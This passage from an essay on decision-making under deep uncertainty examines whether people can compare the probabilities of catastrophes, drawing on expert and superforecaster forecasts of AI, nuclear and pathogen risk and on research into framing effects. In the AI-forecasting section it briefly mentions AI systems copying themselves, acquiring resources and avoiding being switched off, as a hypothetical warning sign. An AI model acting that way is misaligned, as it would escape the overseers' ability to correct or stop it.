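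De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects similar claims from several philosophers. Wesley Salmon, for example, wrote of the "utter intractability" of such a probability. De Canson reconstructs their reasoning roughly like this. We judge how likely a theory is by how well it fits the evidence. But we can't say how well a theory fits the evidence if we don't know what it says, so we have no basis for judging how likely it is that the truth is something we haven't thought of.

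De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't think of anything else it might be. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors had to abandon may reasonably expect to abandon their own. Manski's paper quotes a similar thought from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that many other hypotheses are probably just as possible as ours, but that our minds are "unfitted to conceive" them.

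De Canson also points out that named possibilities can be just as hard to judge as unnamed ones. Someone with no training in physics may hear that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are rival theories and have no idea what either involves. If your friend has never mentioned the novel or the poems, you might find it easier to compare "something else" with its opposite than to compare the novel with the poems.

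These examples work because there is a track record, either of one friend's tastes or of past theories. Catastrophes have something like a track record too. Anyone in 1900 who listed the ways people might destroy themselves would probably have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so it is reasonable to think today's list is also incomplete. But we can't infer from this whether the missing dangers are more likely to cause a catastrophe than the ones we know about.

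Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that people apparently learn to recognise when they are more likely to have overlooked something. This can help with decisions. For example, a regulator may have good reason to expect more surprises from a fish that nobody has released before than from a poison in use for decades. She can then say that an unforeseen disaster is more likely with the fish, even though she can't describe one.

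Comparing an unforeseen danger with a named one is harder. Suppose a catastrophe is going to happen, and its main cause will be a pandemic, a nuclear war or something nobody has thought of. You think a pandemic is twice as likely as a nuclear war, and you have no view about c, the probability that the cause is something else. Then

P(pandemic) = ⅔(1 − c) and P(nuclear war) = ⅓(1 − c).

A pandemic is at least as likely as a nuclear war whatever the value of c, the probability of something unforeseen. But a pandemic is more likely than something unforeseen only if c is below 40 per cent, and you have no view about whether it is. You know only that the probability of a pandemic is at most two thirds, so you can't say whether one is more likely than a draw from an urn with a lower chance of success. Adding "something unforeseen" to the list can therefore remove most of what you could say about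 the named dangers, though it doesn't change their order.

Somebody who thinks this way is a counterexample to the completeness claim. She is also a counterexample to the decision-relevant claim if her choice depends on c, for example if she has to divide a budget between pandemic research and general preparations that would help in any disaster. She can still rank the named dangers, so she isn't completely ignorant. She can probably also judge roughly how likely the unforeseen one is. Most years pass without a large catastrophe that nobody foresaw, so she has good reason to think that one is less likely than not next year.

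### Effects thousands of years away

Nobody can say confidently how many people will be alive in 10,000 years, or whether there will be any. But humans are surely more likely to be extinct by then than to number exactly 8,000,000,001, and that comparison doesn't follow from logic alone. It is enough to support the minimal claim that we aren't completely ignorant, but a government couldn't use it to work out which of its policies would make extinction less likely over so long a period.

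Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and in 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished a simple form of it from a complex one. Holding a door open for a stranger is an example of the simple form. Delaying her by a few seconds could affect when she has children and therefore which people are born, and one of their descendants might start a terrible war or prevent one. But for every such story, there is an equally good one about letting the door close. Your evidence is symmetrical, so even the weak principle of indifference lets you judge the two stories equally likely.

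In the complex form, there are reasons on both sides but they don't match. For example, a charity's mosquito nets save children's lives, but may also change how many children parents have, how fast the economy grows and how much people pollute. Each of these could make the distant future better or worse, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. Saving a few more lives wouldn't obviously settle whether the nets do more good than harm in the long run, so this looks like a gap.

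The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against the natural response that we have to act anyway and so should use our best guess. It defines degrees of belief as weights that reflect how plausible we find the possibilities and that we deliberately use in our decisions. It argues that it is often rational for these weights to be indeterminate. A decision rule for indeterminate beliefs may have counterintuitive results, but the essay maintains that this doesn't justify ad hoc changes to our beliefs. It suggests that the fault may instead lie with impartial consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, however far away they are. The essay seems right about beliefs, since our need to compare options doesn't give us a way to compare them.

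We do know something about certain long-run effects. Farber quotes the climate panel's finding that this century's emissions could have physical effects for at least 10,000 years. Over thousands of years, the sea may rise by more than 2 metres even if warming stops at 1.5–2°C, and by tens of metres with more warming. So high emissions make a city on today's coast more likely to be under water in the distant future. Extinction is also easier to reason about than most outcomes, because it is permanent. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction this century also raises the chance that people will exist in 10,000 years, unless it increases the risk in later centuries enough to cancel this out.

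We can't tell from either comparison whether the distant future as a whole would go better. For someone who gives equal weight to everything that might ever happen, the decision-relevant claim may therefore fail for a great many choices, including ordinary ones such as whether to give to charity. It fails much less often for a government concerned only with the next hundred years, even if both have the same evidence.

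## What do the recorded judgements of experts and the public show?

In 2022 researchers asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear weapons and disease were to wipe out humanity by 2100, and nearly all of them gave numbers. Anyone who gives a higher number for nuclear weapons than for disease has compared the two. If making such comparisons rules out complete ignorance, hardly any of the respondents were completely ignorant of these dangers, even of extinction through AI. But people may give a number only because they were asked for one. If their comparisons come from knowledge, or at least from settled opinion, they should hold when the question is reworded and be consistent with the same people's other answers. People with similar information should also mostly agree on them.

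### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests on near-term events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute worried that discussing deadly pathogens might give somebody dangerous ideas, so it asked about the worst pandemics only in separate surveys before and after the tournament.

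Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Superforecasters were better at this than experts. In an overview of the AI forecasts, however, Hadshar traces their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and have often discussed forecasts with each other. A high score may therefore show only that a forecaster knows her colleagues well.

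According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The table breaks these fears down by cause. "Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from a separate post by the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

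| Median forecast for 2100 | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these causes of extinction and natural pathogens the least likely, but they differed on the two in between. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while the specialists' figures make the pathogen nearly twice as likely as nuclear weapons. The specialists' comparison may not be anyone's opinion, because separate panels estimated the two risks, with thirteen people giving the nuclear figures and only seven the final figures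 for pathogens. Williams reports that the experts taken as a single group agreed with the superforecasters that pathogens were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about which of the two most likely causes of a catastrophe, AI or nuclear weapons, is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, while the specialists thought AI was the more likely cause. Superforecasters also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists thought engineered pathogens were more than three times as likely as natural ones to do so.

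We also can't infer how people would spend money from how likely they think each danger is. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Hadshar suggests they considered work on AI underfunded.

Forecasters who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Two people could therefore disagree widely about how dangerous the world is and still rank its dangers in the same order. But we can't tell from medians how many people held a given order. Suppose three people each fear a different danger, giving it a 3 per cent chance and the other two none. The median for every danger is then zero, so the three are tied, although each person ranks one danger above the others.

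### Do the answers fit together?

The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction, including natural disasters, add up to about 0.47 per cent. Their median for extinction from any cause, which the institute asked about separately, was 1 per cent. Medians can differ in this way even when each forecaster's answers are consistent. The three imaginary forecasters, for example, have a median of zero for each cause and 3 per cent for the total. The superforecasters may also have thought that an unlisted cause was more likely to drive humanity extinct than all the listed ones combined. To find out whether their answers were incoherent, we would have to add up each person's answers.

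Other answers were fairly consistent with each other. In a post on the tournament's broader questions, Williams gives forecasts of the year of human extinction. The experts' 90 per cent range started in 2080, which implies about a 5 per cent chance of extinction by then, close to their direct estimate of 6 per cent by 2100. The superforecasters' range started in 2250, which fits their estimate of 1 per cent by 2100.

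The institute also asked how many people would be born from 2023 onwards. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, three to four times as many people would be born before the median forecast date of human extinction as either group predicted. A falling birth rate could explain that gap. The answers from a survey of college graduates are harder to explain. Their median forecasts were extinction in 2500 and 9 billion future births, but at the current rate 9 billion people will be born in about 70 years. Many graduates probably answered each question without thinking about the other.

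Specialists may do this too. The median biorisk expert expected no biological weapons attack to kill 100,000 people or more before 2050. Yet these experts gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two answers, or may have been thinking of other causes, such as a release by an AI system. The answers don't contradict each other, since a pathogen could also escape by accident and much of the danger could come after 2050, but they are little help in judging whether attacks or accidents are the greater danger.

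Between the surveys before and after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by an order of magnitude. That drop is larger than the sevenfold gap between engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons in the table, so a change of that size could reverse their order. Some of the drop may be due to a change in who answered, since 89 superforecasters completed the first survey and 73 the second. Estimates for catastrophes, as opposed to extinction, stayed within the same order of magnitude.

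### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

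The disagreement could also arise without bias, because two careful researchers can remain far apart if everything they observe fits both of their theories, as may be the case with AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary by Astral Codex Ten, notes that the groups gave similar answers where they had plenty of past data, for example on global warming, and split over things that had never happened, which fits this explanation. The pattern isn't perfect, because they differed less about nuclear war than about AI, although neither has ever caused a catastrophe on the scale the questions described.

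Even with data about nuclear war, forecasters disagreed about how to count past cases. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others counted none, either because those attacks were too small to meet the definition of a catastrophe or because they regarded the Second World War as exceptional. One team wrote that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

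The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, tells Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and by the end largely understood each other's arguments. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring their estimates closer. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

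But the two sides agreed about more than those figures suggest. The sceptics thought there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group said 88 per cent. For a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. Both sides also said they would think AI more dangerous if an independent body found that current systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

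There was the same kind of agreement among participants in the main tournament who answered a survey after it ended. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent in the tournament to 1 per cent when the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. These are comparisons of one danger with and without an extra assumption, which Keynes thought we can make even when we can't rank different dangers. They are useful if a policy clearly makes the assumption more or less likely to come true, but much less useful if the policy also creates a danger of another kind.

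### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI progress, and their answers let us check whether one group's judgement deserves more trust than another's.

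*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

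Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. The experts did better here, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction. Across the tournament, the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so their record gives us little help in choosing between the two orders in the table.

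### Changing how people answer

The way researchers ask for an estimate can change the answer enormously. The institute tried two versions of its extinction questions on the public. Some people answered in percentages, while others answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of other very rare events. In a discussion under the institute's announcement, a reader pointed out that the second version lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

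Such a change would turn an estimate of 2 per cent into 1 in 50 million. The same people would then rate extinction as more likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of a million in one format, and less likely in the other. They may have had no settled opinion on the matter. Two dangers could still keep their order if the change of format shrank both estimates by a similar factor, but the order of a catastrophe and a draw from an urn could reverse, because the probability of the draw is fixed.

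The readers disagreed about the cause. One suspected the use of odds, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for things like elections. Another thought the examples mattered more. An experiment that changes both at once can't separate their effects. The employee expected a smaller effect on the experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on the superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform their estimates. Karger says in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

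### Listing the options differently

Smaller changes of wording can also move people's estimates. Consider these two questions:

- What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week?
- What is the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday?

The two phrasings mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from a probability of one half with the first phrasing and one seventh with the second. The partition problem, raised earlier as an objection to a principle, here describes how people think.

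The psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich tested such pairs of questions in 2003, and Ding and Feldman summarise their results in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. In one study, 41 people saw wording that suggests two possibilities and 53 saw wording that suggests many. Nineteen per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second gave the answer that follows from treating all the listed possibilities as equally likely, such as one seventh for a day of the week. The overall difference between the groups' estimates was about half a standard deviation.

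The wording mattered even when people had some information. In another study, 73 people read part of a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated how likely the candidate was to get the job. The median estimate was 40 per cent with the first kind of wording and 23 per cent with the second. With the first wording, the typical person would therefore say that the candidate's success is more likely than drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are marked, but with the second they would say it is less likely.

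Ding and Feldman repeated several of these studies with 603 Americans and found mostly the same pattern, but weaker effects. They found no consistent support for one of the original questions, nor for a study in which the wording seemed to affect people's choices. In that study, 23 per cent of 74 people chose a riskier option after the first kind of wording and 11 per cent of 70 after the second. So the effect seems real for estimates but doubtful for choices.

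Professionals who assess risks often work from a list. In 2005 Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that people who divide probability among listed outcomes start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. If they are right, a risk assessor who splits "pandemic" into four kinds but leaves "war" as one item will tend to make pandemics look more likely than if she had listed each once. Specialists who use her report could then agree partly because of how she divided the list.

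### "Fifty-fifty" and other ways of having no idea

Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I have no idea", and the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that this happens often. A researcher who records such an answer as 50 per cent reports a probability that the respondent never gave.

When people say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea, their answers can badly distort survey results on rare catastrophes. Suppose that 80 people put the chance of a nuclear war next year at 1 per cent and another 20 say "fifty-fifty" for this reason. The average is then 10.8 per cent, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The median is still 1 per cent, but it doesn't show that a fifth of the sample had no view. In Fox and Rottenstreich's first study, 19 per cent of people answered one half when the wording of the question suggested two possibilities, compared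 with 8 per cent when it suggested many.

Many people give ranges when researchers accept them. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked older Americans without dementia how likely they were to develop it. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), they report that nearly half had imprecise probabilities in mind, and that almost a third of those with a precise figure had rounded it. These answers, like the ranges people gave in Halevy and colleagues' experiment, are evidence against treating every answer as an exact probability, but they are not evidence of complete ignorance.

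Forecasters in the tournament had to give each estimate as a single number. Someone with a range in mind had to pick a point within it, and someone with no view could copy a number from a colleague or the literature. Their answers would look the same as carefully worked-out estimates.

### The conjunction fallacy

People also misjudge some comparisons that logic alone settles. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 participants in a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than one of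 them.

No single analyst contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. But in other experiments people often made the same mistake when they saw both possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how coherent a story is, and an invasion supplies a reason for the break. Because we usually imagine catastrophes as stories, a detailed account of how an engineered virus escapes and spreads may seem more likely than just "a pandemic", even though every added detail makes it less likely.

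Mistakes like these show that people can be willing to compare dangers without being good at it. They don't undermine the minimal claim if it is only about the judgements people hold. But if the claim is that people's evidence justifies their comparisons, a survey in which everybody answers is weak support. Rewording a question doesn't change the evidence, so a comparison that reverses when the question is reworded can't be based on the evidence alone.

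### A better test

None of these studies was designed to measure how often decision-makers can compare the likelihoods they need. To find out, researchers could start by searching the files of regulators, health ministries and defence departments in several countries for decisions in which somebody had recognised a possible catastrophe. They could then draw a random sample of these decisions, with a separate sample for new technologies.

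For each decision, they would next write down the comparison it depends on. For the virus laboratory, that is whether it is more likely to prevent a catastrophic pandemic or to cause one. They would put this question to the officials responsible and to outside specialists, with four possible answers: the first is more likely, the second is more likely, they are equally likely, or "I cannot compare them". Anyone who chose the last answer would say whether she had no opinion or had one she didn't trust enough to state. Stefánsson's definition covers both cases, but better evidence might help someone who distrusts her opinion, while someone with no opinion may not know how to start comparing the two.

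Each person should also answer some easier questions, such as whether the laboratory is less likely to cause a pandemic tomorrow than a coin is to land heads. If officials can answer these but not the main question, the minimal claim holds but the decision-relevant claim fails. Researchers could also include a pair of invented chemicals that nobody can know anything about. People who confidently say which of these is more dangerous are probably guessing on the other questions too.

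Some people who answer "equally likely" may be unable to compare the two sides, so the researchers would follow up with the small-improvement test, adding a small extra chance to each side in turn. If someone still thinks neither side is more likely when the extra chance is 5 per cent, her first answer probably meant that she couldn't compare them.

A few weeks later, everyone would answer again with the wording changed. This version would reverse the order of the two possibilities, divide one of them into several kinds, and show half the sample examples of rare events. The researchers would randomise these changes separately to tell which had an effect. They would count a comparison as stable only if it kept its direction throughout.

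Stable comparisons can still be wrong, so a second panel would judge whether the evidence for each decision supported an order, a tie or neither, without seeing the officials' answers. The panel's verdicts would also be judgements, so researchers could test how far to trust them by giving the panel old decisions with known outcomes, although few of those would involve anything as rare as a global catastrophe.

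The number of cases needed depends on what "almost never" means. Some of the tournament's forecasters used a shortcut called the rule of three for events that had never happened. If something hasn't occurred in n independent cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Researchers would therefore need about 60 decisions without an example of complete ignorance to show that it occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of decisions, and about 300 to show that it occurs in fewer than 1 per cent. They would need the same numbers again for new technologies alone, which could mean collecting cases from many countries over several years.
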